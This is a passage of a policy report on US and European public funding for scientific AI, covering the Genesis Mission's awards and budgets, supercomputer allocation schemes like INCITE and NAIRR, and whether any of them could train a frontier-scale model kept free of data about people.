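PathForward's vendors were willing to pay 40% because they could sell the results to others. By May 2024, AMD's GPUs were in seven of the world's 20 most energy-efficient supercomputers. A company that trained a model without data about people would have few other buyers for it. It might contribute something for the sake of the training methods, but the model itself would be more like ASCI's specialised software, which the government had to pay for. The government also has less influence over chipmakers than it had in 2017. The public contribution to PathForward eventually passed $280 million, which is less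 than Nvidia's data-centre business now takes in each working day.

The speed of AI development is an even bigger problem. A 50-fold gain over seven years is about 75% a year, but the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, it would grow 50-fold in under two and a half years. ECP's managers fixed its purpose in a 2016 document that, Kothe says, people came to treat as "Commandments". AI took off while the project was under way, but he and his colleagues needed six months to persuade their sponsors to let them start any formal work on it. That work began with $500,000 for each of eight laboratories. Kothe estimates that AI received less than 5% of ECP's spending, which would be under $90 million. He calls this a missed opportunity, but doubts that the project should have cut other work to make room for AI. A programme to build a frontier-scale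 model would need a target that moves with the field, which is harder to audit than a fixed one.

The exascale machines are too slow for a frontier-scale training run. Aurora reached 10.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on a benchmark that uses the less precise arithmetic common in AI. At that speed, the 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP example run would occupy the whole machine for about two years. Real training could be faster or slower than the benchmark, but no laboratory would give up its main computer for nearly that long when researchers across the country apply to use it. A run the size of Evo 2's would take two or three days. The exascale machines are therefore big enough for most existing scientific models, and the Department has since turned to partnerships with chip and cloud companies for larger ones.

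It is also unclear whether a science-only model would have the same political protection as these programmes. ASCI's costs rose by 70% and GAO criticised its management at length, yet the auditors recommended closer supervision, not cuts. Without ASCI, nobody could have vouched for the nuclear arsenal. Weapons mattered less to the exascale effort. Only El Capitan was for classified work, though that work helped to justify the whole initiative. Competition with China also helped, and the Department's 2017 announcement noted that America's fastest computer ranked behind two Chinese ones. Kothe adds that ECP spread its money thinly to cover ten of the Department's programme offices, generally with one application for each scientific field. That was probably inefficient, but it gave many officials a reason to defend the budget. A single large model would concentrate the money, and would need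 support from scientists whose grants it might displace.

Skilled staff were already scarce in the 1990s. Los Alamos missed several ASCI milestones in 1998 because it couldn't hire enough software developers, and the Department let it offer higher salaries. AI companies now compete for the same kind of people with far more money, which has made the shortage worse. ECP trained more than 1,000 researchers to program GPUs and lasted long enough for students to finish their degrees on it. But it ended without a formal successor, and Kothe regrets that the vendor research had no second round. An exascale computer stays useful for years after the project that prepared for it closes, but a frontier-scale model could fall behind within a year. A government that wanted to stay at the frontier would therefore have to keep paying for new models.

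## The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is an American government programme to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The Department of Energy leads it, through many of the laboratories that took part in the Exascale Computing Project. Officials say it will double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Part of it resembles what supporters of science-only AI want, since it funds models of physical data and plans to run them on very large computers. But the programme does not limit what its models may learn, and much of its support comes from companies that sell general-purpose models and the chips to run them.

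### What the order requires

The executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the Secretary of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform", but it cannot fund the work because only Congress can give federal agencies money. The platform is supposed to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud computing, simulation software, robotic laboratories and AI agents that plan and run experiments. It must also offer scientific foundation models, large models trained on data from one or more sciences and then adapted to many tasks in those fields. The training data would come largely from federal scientific datasets, which the order describes as the largest such collection in the world. That is a promising start for science-only AI, because data such as particle accelerator readings contain almost nothing about people.

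The order gave the Secretary a series of deadlines, which fall on these dates:

| Days after the order | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 national challenges for the mission |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers available to it |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review the government's robotic laboratories |
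| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |

Only the last task involves making something work, and the Secretary only has to "seek to" do it, if Congress provides the money.

The Department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, including fusion energy, critical minerals, water supply and the electricity grid (Zhang 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, finds that the Department drew them largely from projects already under way at its 17 laboratories. The challenge on cheaper nuclear power, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's digital twins, computer models that copy the behaviour of a real plant. The order compares Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but IFP points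 out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. IFP wants the Department to choose a handful of challenges and to decide whether they matter more than the platform.

The Department showed the platform in public on 22 July 2026, at a summit in Washington. After several delays, officials played a pre-recorded video of researchers combining simulation agents with laboratory datasets and their own tools, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Officials put the most emphasis on a single login that works for every partner institution. This is useful because getting an account at another organisation's computing centre can be difficult, but it does not demonstrate the platform on a scientific challenge, and a recording is weak evidence that the pieces work together.

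### From announcement to award

The first awards came two weeks after the order. Zhang (2025) reports in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the Department announced $320 million, mostly for national laboratories. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and scientific data for researchers across the country. Argonne received $30 million to lead the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which builds models and shared tools. The other $250 million went to research that combines computing with physics, materials and other sciences.

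The Department put the Genesis label on a good deal of work that it would probably have funded anyway. Two weeks is too short for a competition of this size, and Zhang notes that the Department had opened some of the competitions in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne receives DOE funding to advance AI for science* lists an institute for scientific software called RAPIDS3, whose name suggests it is at least the third in a series.

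A larger competition, offering $293 million, followed in March 2026. The Department chose 278 of more than 5,000 applications, according to E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research*. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build and run nuclear plants faster and more cheaply. FedScoop puts the total for the July awards at $250 million. If that includes the nuclear project, the other 277 average just under $700,000 each.

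In October, the Department added 12 larger projects worth $159 million and six more small ones, bringing the total to 297, all of them push funding. The larger awards average about $13 million over three years. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which relays a report from *Science News*, puts the first-year total at $434 million and says that most of the small grants last nine months.

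The Department has divided $434 million among 297 teams. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the whole sum would not cover the GPU rental for one frontier-scale training run. Dividing the money is reasonable for most sciences, where data are scarcer than compute, but the awards so far do not show whether a government can build one very large model.

The clearest source of new money is a budget law from July 2025, four months before the order, which gave the Department $150 million for civilian AI models and data and its nuclear weapons agency $115 million for AI. According to IFP, most of the remaining money for the December awards and the March competition comes from the Department's regular annual budget or from research funds that the laboratories control themselves. That money was already part of science funding, though it may be new to AI.

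On 22 July, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios announced a much larger total of more than $5 billion in commitments from more than 15 agencies. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes these as research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities, and agencies may already have paid for the datasets and facilities. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the Defense Department alone expected to commit more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and another $1.3 billion beyond that, or about 30% of the total. The $5 billion is best read as the combined value of what agencies plan to contribute under the Genesis name.

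| Sum | What it is | Is it new public money? |
|---|---|---|
| $265 million | July 2025 law | Yes |
| $320 million | December 2025 awards | Partly, through the July 2025 law |
| $434 million | 297 research projects, July to October 2026 | Mostly not |
| Over $5 billion | Commitments by more than 15 agencies | Unclear, probably a minority |
| $2.4 billion | Companies' tools and computing credits | No, it is private |
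| $1.2 billion | White House request for 2027 | No, and Congress has not agreed to it |

### The request for 2027

The Department of Energy created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in November 2025 to run Genesis. Congress gave the office no money for 2026, and the department requests $1.2 billion for 2027 in its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* that the White House wanted to take this $1.2 billion from funds that Congress had approved for hydrogen energy under President Biden.

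Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft from November 2026 would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for work related to Genesis across three of the Department's offices. That is close to the first year's $434 million, so it would keep the research programme at roughly its present size but leave little for new computers. As of late November, Congress had not passed a budget for the year that began in October, and a stopgap law was holding the Department's spending at 2026 levels until 11 December.

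Darío Gil, the Department's under secretary for science and the director of Genesis, says the mission is "limited by funding". He calls it a decade-long effort that can't reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. There is some precedent, since Congress funded the weapons simulation programme and the exascale project for years. But supporters of those programmes could point to a machine or a set of tests. IFP thinks Congress should require clear goals and a spending plan before providing the money. It also notes that the Biden administration proposed a similar effort, called FASST, which never got past planning.

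### The dispute over other research

Physicists and biologists worry that Genesis is growing at their expense. The concern dates from November 2025, when the Department announced its new AI office. The journalist Adrian Cho reported at the time that scientists feared the Department would create the office from parts of the Office of Science, which has a budget of about $8.2 billion and is the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. According to Zhang, as of April 2026 the Department had announced no plans to move programmes from the Office of Science to the new office.

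The same month, however, the White House proposed cutting the Office of Science by 13%, to $7.14 billion. Biological and environmental research would lose 54% of its budget, and much of the remainder would focus on AI and Genesis. Basic energy sciences, which includes much of the Department's work on materials and chemistry, would lose 20%. The White House also proposed cutting mathematics and computing research, and said that consolidating it would free money for AI, quantum technology and high-performance computing. The proposal shows what the administration wanted, but Congress had not approved any of it by November.

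The amount of money officials have already moved is less clear. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* claims that the nuclear physics grants budget fell by 18%, that the Department redirected a further 10% to Genesis, and that about a third of the grants expiring in 2026 would go unrenewed as a result. Granted AI sells services to grant applicants, and this report treats its figures as unverified.

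Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research money (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). He has publicly argued for more money overall, and he may well want other research to keep its share. But if most of the Department's Genesis money comes from regular budgets and those budgets don't grow, Genesis projects leave less money for other projects. If the whole $434 million had come from the Office of Science, it would equal about 5% of that office's annual budget. The true share is smaller because the nuclear energy and electricity offices fund some of the projects. That is far less than the cuts the White House proposed, so if physicists lose grants in the next few years, the general budget will probably be a bigger cause than Genesis.

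For an individual scientist, the difference may not matter much. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) describes Farren Isaacs, a Yale biologist who learned in January that the government would not renew his grant because the programme was ending. He then won money from Genesis because his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes, and he called himself fortunate. A colleague with an equally good project and no use for AI would have had no similar programme to apply to. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* reports a related warning from Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio, not a substitute for it.

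### The partnership machines

The laboratories are getting their new AI computers through partnerships with chip and cloud companies. Argonne is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two machines, Solstice and the smaller Equinox. Oak Ridge is getting Lux, which uses AMD chips. When the Department announced Lux in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the companies would supply the capital and the machines, the Department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. Oak Ridge has also ordered Discovery, the successor to its exascale machine Frontier, from HPE and AMD in a more conventional purchase, with delivery planned for 2028.

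Solstice matters most for science-only AI. Its 100,000 chips match those in the example run, so it could complete that run in 90 days if it did nothing else, or in six months if the companies used half of the machine. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, renting Solstice for a year would cost about $2.2 billion, so each tenth of its time is worth $219 million, half of what the Department awarded to research projects in the first year. A small change in how scientists and the companies split the machine could matter more to scientists than any of the grant competitions.

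The public also pays for the machines, although the companies supply them. Part of the $1.2 billion request was for running Lux, Equinox and Solstice and for upgrading the buildings and equipment around them. The Department of Energy also lists buying supercomputers among the uses of the money, so the companies' capital may not cover everything. Solstice would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours of electricity a year if each of its chips used as much as Epoch AI estimates for the older chips that trained Grok 4. That would cost between $88 million and $220 million a year at the 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch assumes. Newer chips need more power, so the actual cost could be higher.

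The laboratories planned to deploy Lux and Equinox in 2026. Solstice is less certain because Congress has rejected the funding request that would have helped pay for it. Companies might cover the shortfall, but they would probably want more of the computing time in return.

IFP doubts that the Department should try to lead in AI computing. Industry spends more than $100 billion on data centres, far more than the government could match, so IFP suggests that the Department might do better to coordinate others and reduce their risks. This advice makes sense for a programme that only needs general-purpose models, but not for science-only AI, because companies have no commercial reason to train such a model on their much larger computers.

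### How much of the programme is science-only

Genesis pays for models of physical data and for agents that use language models, often within the same project.

ModCon was initially central to the mission's work on models. The Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026) names 16 early model teams, whose subjects include combustion, critical minerals, cosmology, nuclear power, particle accelerators, magnetic fusion, biology and the power grid. Most of these teams work with measurements and simulations, so their models could come close to science-only AI. The models are likely to be small. Even if ModCon spent all of its $30 million on the 16 teams, they would receive an average of less than $2 million each. That would roughly cover one final training run the size of Evo 2's, but no staff.

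Other parts of ModCon build tools that every team can use, including a framework for AI agents, software that helps models improve themselves, and a system that reasons over text, images and other data. Tools like these usually rely on a general-purpose language model. ModCon has a team for AI security and safety, but its plan doesn't include leaving out data about people.

Argonne's project list has the same mixture. In one project, researchers are building physics-based AI that predicts how tiny flaws form and spread inside a material. In another, they are developing a research planner that draws on materials science papers and assigns tasks to reasoning agents. A third, RoSA, collects data on human scientists at work to train a robot assistant. A model that learns how a chemist handles a flask learns little about the chemist's beliefs, but it does learn to predict people's actions, which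 is part of what should be avoided under the safety argument.

The 12 larger projects from October lean somewhat further towards physical data. The Department now calls the technology "Super Intelligence" in its announcements, though the projects are mostly modest in scale and specific in purpose:

- Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology will use AI to speed up lattice quantum chromodynamics, in which physicists calculate how quarks behave by dividing space and time into a grid.
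- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a digital twin of its SPARC fusion device. The team will train fast approximate models so that operators can plan the next fusion pulse from the control room, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*.
- A team at the University of Illinois will use chemical language models, which learn from molecules written as text, to propose compounds that grip rare-earth metals and release them in response to an electrical signal. The team will then test the proposals in the laboratory.
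- The University of California San Diego will expand the database of known RNA structures fivefold to train new models, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The RNA project probably best matches what supporters of science-only AI should want from a state, because it pays for new measurements. The new structures will also remain useful after today's models are obsolete, though anyone can train a general-purpose model on them too.

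At least four of the 12 projects centre on assistants, agents or writing software with AI. Northeastern University will build an automated assistant to help run a rare isotope facility, and an Argonne team will use AI to write and check code for supercomputers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). A Berkeley team will extend an existing AI assistant to more particle accelerators, and a University of California Irvine team will build a multi-agent system for geothermal energy. The models aren't named in the project descriptions, but general-purpose language models are the obvious choice.

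Every team can also use leading general-purpose commercial models through the platform's Model Access Gateway, without buying them separately. According to the demonstration video, researchers only need to pick a model and generate a key to start working. Companies usually charge for these models by the token, so the free tokens are a subsidy. A team with $700,000 for nine months could not train its own model to read the literature and plan experiments, but it can use one through the gateway.

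The companies pay for much of the mission. In February 2026, the Department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, whose members contribute computing power, tokens and expertise in exchange for access to the Department's data, staff and facilities. It had about 40 members in July and about 70 by November. In October, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also took part. By November, the total had reached $2.5 billion.

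These pledges are more than five times what the Department awarded to research projects in the first year, but the comparison overstates the companies' contributions. The companies presumably value them at about the selling price, and credits cost less than that to supply. Nearly two-thirds of the $2.4 billion comes from the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Depending on the terms, scientists could use computing time from those two companies to train models on physical data. They can use tokens from OpenAI only to get answers from an existing model, which includes a model of humans.

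A minister who wanted a science-only programme would therefore have to turn down the companies' gifts, close the gateway, tell hundreds of teams to stop using tools that their colleagues elsewhere rely on, and find public money to replace what the companies offer. Nobody in charge of Genesis has shown any interest in this, and they have little reason to, since safety from human models was never one of the programme's aims. IFP reports that off-the-shelf language models alone won't be enough for the challenges and that many of the challenges need purpose-built models. Genesis will therefore probably keep paying for narrow models because general-purpose models can't do the job alone, not out of any principle about data.

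As the programme has grown, it has also moved closer to using data about people. The challenges the White House announced in July include training models on veterans' electronic health records and genomes to detect disease earlier, and using long-running health studies to look for the causes of chronic illness. Some of the other challenges concern weapons. Models trained on health records mostly learn about bodies and might save a lot of lives. But the records also contain doctors' notes on how patients live and what they say, so this part of Genesis doesn't fit the definition of science-only AI. Removing the notes would make the models worse at their task.

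### Results after one year

Genesis has not yet produced much that an outsider could check. Most of the figures officials give are for inputs, such as 297 projects, about 70 consortium members and hundreds of datasets that the laboratories have prepared for use in AI. Preparing the datasets is more of an achievement than it sounds. Gil says that putting a dataset online doesn't make it ready for AI, and a model's developers can lose months to missing labels and inconsistent units.

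Other numbers are targets. The nuclear challenge aims to halve the time it takes to deliver a plant and to cut operating costs by more than half. Fermilab's project on chips for extreme environments aims to shorten design work from months to minutes. Northeastern's assistant is supposed to free hundreds of hours of research time a year. Gil spoke to Congress in December 2025 of AI models speeding up work by 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times compared with traditional systems. Such gains are plausible when a trained model replaces a slow simulation, but they apply to one step of the research. If a simulation takes up a tenth of a project's time, making it 10,000 times faster shortens the project by about 10%.

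It is too early to call the lack of results a failure. The small grants began in the second half of 2026 and mostly last nine months, so their first results should arrive in the spring of 2027. The larger projects run until about 2029. The programme's design is a more serious worry. The exascale project had a measurable target for each program, but Genesis aims to double the productivity of American science, which is much harder to measure and depends on many things besides AI.

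According to Zhang, Gil has suggested judging the mission by its computing capacity, the size and readiness of its datasets, how well its models solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. Measuring adoption may push the programme further from science-only AI, because commercial models are ready now and free to users, whereas a good model of fusion plasma may take years to build and serve only a few hundred specialists. If officials need early evidence of success to show Congress, they are most likely to find it in the gateway.

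## Public compute and how it is shared out

A scientist who wants to train a model, not just query a commercial one through the Genesis gateway, needs time on a large computer. The American government owns several and lets researchers apply to use them, an arrangement known as public compute. It is push funding given as machine time instead of money. The rules are meant to divide a machine among many teams, which is a problem for science-only AI because a frontier-scale run needs a whole machine for months.

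### From application to expiry

The Department of Energy's main scheme, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), awards up to 60% of the available time on the exascale machines Frontier and Aurora. According to INCITE (2025), about 30% goes through the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which favours work aligned with the Department's mission. The directors of the two computing centres hand out the other 10%.

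Computing time is measured in node-hours, where one node-hour is an hour on one of the machine's separate computers, or nodes. A Frontier node has four GPUs, so a node-hour there is four GPU-hours. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply for time, and they pay only if they want to keep their results private.

Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar (2026) explain how to apply in *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar*. A team first asks a centre's director for a small start-up allocation to adapt its code to the machine and test it. It then writes up to 15 pages on the science and the method, with measurements showing that the code runs efficiently on many nodes. A separate table lists the node-hours each milestone needs. Panels of scientists judge the proposals' merit, and centre staff judge whether the code is ready. A committee of managers then picks the winners, subject to the Department's approval.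 The main criterion is potential scientific impact, according to INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*.

Applications for 2027 closed on 15 June 2026, and the awards start on 1 February 2027. The largest training runs will nearly triple in size between those dates if they keep growing fivefold a year.

Awards also expire. A project can run for up to three years, but its leader must apply for renewal each year, and INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* rule out extensions beyond the agreed term. Under ALCF's *Pullback Policy*, which covers Argonne's machines, a project that has used less than 10% of its hours by 1 May can lose up to 30% of its remaining hours. By 1 September, the maximum loss rises to 75%. The centre discusses each case with the project's leader before deciding.

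These rules keep an expensive machine busy and suit teams that run simulations all year. They suit model training less well, because a team may spend most of the year preparing data and testing small models, then need nearly all of its computing hours at once.

Demand for 2026 was about twice the supply:

| Machine | Node-hours requested | Node-hours awarded | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 82 million | 37 million | 50 |
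| Aurora | 53 million | 29.3 million | 37 |
| Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine | 6.9 million | 2.45 million | 15 |

INCITE supported 75 projects in all, some of which use more than one machine. Berrill and colleagues report that reviewers found merit in 88% of the 142 proposals, so about 50 proposals with merit received no award. Competition has grown since the 2024 round, when INCITE received 108 proposals and also made 75 awards, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*.

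Demand is probably higher than the table shows. INCITE tells applicants to expect between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours per machine and to justify anything larger explicitly, so they are unlikely to request enough time to train a frontier-scale model.

### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pools resources that other organisations already have. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Researchers apply for time on federal supercomputers, credits for commercial clouds, datasets or access to finished models. NAIRR has supported more than 800 projects and has over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The project total doesn't show how much each project received or how many applicants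 NSF turned away, so supply and demand are harder to compare here than for INCITE.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). On 1 September, NSF announced an operations centre to turn it into a lasting programme. Bruch (2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the operations centre under a five-year, $35 million award. The centre will operate the national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply computers and data, and train users. The award does not cover research or new machines, according to GrantExec's summary of NSF's call, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

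NAIRR therefore has about $7 million a year for its central office, while its computing power depends on what agencies and companies choose to contribute. Congress has not passed a law establishing it, so it also depends on NSF's annual budget and priorities. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish it. The federal task force that designed NAIRR recommended $2.6 billion over six years in 2023. Even that would pay for fewer than five of the $540 million runs discussed earlier, with nothing left for other researchers.

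### State schemes

Some states are building their own shared computers. The best known project is Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutions with computers at the University at Buffalo. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed it in January 2024 at a cost of more than $400 million, including up to $275 million from the state. If the consortium spent $400 million entirely on renting chips at $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would get 160 million GPU-hours, about three-quarters of what the example run needs. Its members would be unlikely to pool those hours for one model, since each joined to get computing time for its own researchers.

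NSF announced a $100 million programme in August 2026 to encourage similar consortia, with up to ten regional hubs at first. The federal money will pay for coordination, staff development and training in AI for science. States, universities, philanthropists and companies will have to supply the machines. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the partners' pooled resources would provide more computing power than any one partner or federal programme could alone. That is hard to believe, because ten hubs would spread the chips over ten sites, and the federal contribution would average $10 million per hub.

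### One machine and fifty projects

Frontier's 9,856 nodes contain 39,424 GPUs, which would supply 345 million GPU-hours if they all ran for every hour of a year. That total can't be compared directly with the 216 million GPU-hours that the example run needs, because the example assumes Blackwell chips. Frontier's older AMD chips have less than a sixth of Blackwell's peak speed in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. The last column of the table corrects for this.

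| Time on Frontier | Node-hours | GPU-hours | Share of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine for a year | 86 million | 345 million | 24% |
| All INCITE awards for 2026 | 37 million | 148 million | 10% |
| Largest award | 1.4 million | 5.6 million | 0.4% |
| Average award | 740,000 | 3 million | 0.2% |

The largest award is apparently that of a University of Michigan team, which simulates swarms of soft, self-propelled particles. Training the example model would take about 250 awards of that size. Put another way, it would take the whole of Frontier about four years. (The earlier estimate of two years for Aurora used the machine's benchmark speed, which real training rarely matches.)

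INCITE made a bigger award on Aurora to AuroraGPT, Argonne's effort to build large language models for science. The project received 3 million node-hours, a tenth of everything INCITE awarded on that machine (INCITE, 2026). That is about 12 days of the whole computer, or roughly 10²⁵ FLOP at benchmark speed, which is 1.5% of the example run. The team plans models as large as 400 billion parameters, or larger. By the usual rule, the award would be enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on at most 4 or 5 trillion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024.

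At smaller scales, sharing works well for science-only AI. The average Frontier award would cover about two-thirds of a final training run the size of Evo 2's, and the Michigan award would cover more than one full run. Other projects use their computing time to produce training data. A team led by the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory has 600,000 node-hours on Frontier to run more than a million simulations of turbulence in fusion devices, then train fast approximate models on the results. For sciences that are short of measurements, this may be the most useful thing a public supercomputer can do for AI. Sharing therefore conflicts only with frontier-scale training, and this matters most to those who want one system that reasons across all of science.

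### Proposals to change the rules

**Reserving capacity for one national model.** The government could set aside part of a public machine for a single training run, chosen once and exempt from the annual competition. This is the most direct way to address the problem shown by the arithmetic above. It would also suit science-only AI because, with one team and one body of training data, officials could write a data restriction into the agreement and check that the data complied before the run began.

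Reserving older machines would achieve little, since even all of INCITE's time on Frontier would supply only a tenth of the example run each year. Solstice, the planned machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, is a better candidate. Reserving a fifth of it would finish the run in about 15 months, by which time the largest commercial runs might be seven times bigger. A larger share would be faster but would leave less room for other projects, and reviewers already can't fit in all the ones they rate highly. The main objection is that dozens of fields would give up results they could count on for one uncertain model. A reservation is easier to defend on a new machine because no one depends on it yet.

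**Publicly owned AI developers.** Supporters of "public AI" want the state to employ the staff and own the models and computers. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) that relying on a few private companies for the technology is itself a security risk. A public developer would also not need to recover its costs from customers, which removes the commercial reason for training on data about people. It could keep a team together between projects, which neither the exascale project nor a three-year INCITE award allows.

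The usual objection to a public AI developer is that it would struggle to match the industry's pay and pace, so it could spend billions on a model that is out of date when it appears. Science-only AI also fits poorly with the aims behind much of the interest in public AI, which comes from people who want trustworthy assistants for schools, benefit offices and citizens, or an alternative to the commercial chatbots. Those systems need to understand people. A public developer created for these purposes could build a model that knows only physics and chemistry, but its founders would have no reason to ask for one.

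The state could give researchers vouchers to spend with commercial cloud companies, as NAIRR already does on a small scale. This is quick because the state doesn't have to build anything, and researchers can choose newer chips than a public machine offers. They can also start when their data are ready instead of waiting for the next annual call.

Vouchers would expose researchers to rising rental prices. A $100,000 voucher buys 40,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour, but only about 20,000 at the price the Blackwell B200 reached on one marketplace in spring 2026. The state would also own no computers when the scheme ended. The scheme suits narrow models much better than frontier-scale ones, because a voucher would not cover the multi-year contracts on which companies rent large clusters.

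### Whether anyone asks about people

None of the schemes whose rules are described here asks applicants whether their project models people. INCITE's application form has questions about proprietary or sensitive information and export controls. The limits on subject are also loose. ACCESS, an NSF-backed scheme for sharing university machines, welcomes any work that can benefit from its computers. NERSC, a Department of Energy computing centre in California, is probably the strictest. Proposals there must support the mission of the Department's Office of Science, but that office funds computing research as well as physics, so a language model project could qualify.

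INCITE's 2026 awards show what comes through a competition based on scientific merit:

| Project | What the model learns from | Award (node-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT | General text, code and scientific data | 3 million on Aurora |
| Veterans' health model | Over 20 years of health records from millions of veterans | 700,000 on Frontier, 100,000 on Aurora |
| Biological network model | Gene and protein networks, added to Meta's Llama 4 | 750,000 on Frontier |
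| Genome model | DNA from all domains of life | 400,000 on Aurora |
| Fusion turbulence model | Plasma simulations | 600,000 on Frontier |

The last two come close to science-only AI. The biological network model starts with whatever Llama 4 learned about people, as LOGOS did with its own parent model. The veterans' project is the clearest case of a model of people, since one of its two main tasks is to identify patients at high risk of suicide. It could save lives, and reviewers who judge proposals on scientific impact were right to take it seriously. But their criteria don't distinguish predictions about people from predictions about plasmas.

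The centres already restrict what data their machines may hold. Berrill and colleagues list personally identifiable information, classified material and information about developing weapons of mass destruction among the prohibited kinds. The rule on personal information protects people's identities, but it doesn't stop a model from learning how people behave. A centre could add general text and behavioural data to the list for some of its computing time, and require applicants to declare what their models learn from. Staff couldn't read every training set, so they would have to rely largely on those declarations. Persuading the Department to adopt the rule would be harder, because it would exclude AuroraGPT, which probably received the largest award INCITE made on any one machine for 2026.

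## State programmes in Europe, the United Kingdom, Japan and China

Europe, Britain, Japan and China also fund scientific AI, but each distributes the money differently. This affects how fast a programme can move, how large a model it could pay for, and who could insist that developers leave out data about people.

### Europe's research calls

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the calls for most EU research funding, and institutions from several countries usually apply together. Its plans for scientific AI are in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). The centrepiece is RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe), which some of its supporters think of as a "CERN for AI". RAISE is a "virtual institute" with no laboratory, and it coordinates computers, data, grants and researchers that belong to other organisations.

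The European Commission launched a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme (*Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, 2025). The money is for research networks in particular sciences, doctoral training, automated laboratories and scientific foundation models. One call, listed in CORDIS's *Apply AI*, asks for a consortium of leading AI research institutes, each with its own facilities and research teams. Spreading the money this way gives many countries a stake in the programme but leaves little for any one model. Even if the whole €107 million were spent on computing, it would cover less than a quarter of the rent for the example run. Science|Business (2025) reported worries about the pilot's scale, speed and flexibility in the week of the launch.

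RAISE is only a small part of the EU's spending on scientific AI. The Commission puts Horizon Europe's 2025 spending on AI in science at about €700 million and wants to double that by 2028. The 2025 figure is nearly twice what Genesis awarded to research projects in its first year, though the two totals may count different things. The money funds models of people as well as of physical data. In the F-IMAGE project, researchers used AI to classify seismic signals and track how faults behave during earthquakes, which is close to science-only AI. In AI-PREVENT, they applied AI to health and lifestyle data to identify people who need preventive care.

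European countries buy their largest computers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which the EU and the participating countries fund. It is also setting up 19 "AI factories", centres that give researchers and small companies computing time and technical help. The most powerful machine among them is JUPITER in Germany, which is equivalent to about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). An H100 is about 40% as fast as a Blackwell chip, so the example run would occupy all of JUPITER for about two and a half years.

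EuroHPC JU lets selected EU-funded projects use its supercomputers without a second scientific review and gives them priority over other applicants. In the United States, a team with a research grant has to win a separate competition for time on Frontier or Aurora.

The best-known models to come from these machines are language models. A group of European universities and companies trained EuroLLM, which covers all the EU's official languages, on the MareNostrum 5 computer in Barcelona. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of about 20 institutions, is building open models with a similar aim. European governments want such models because the leading commercial ones come from America and China and tend to work less well in smaller languages. These models are nearly the opposite of science-only AI, because they have to learn from human writing to serve speakers of languages such as Estonian or Maltese.

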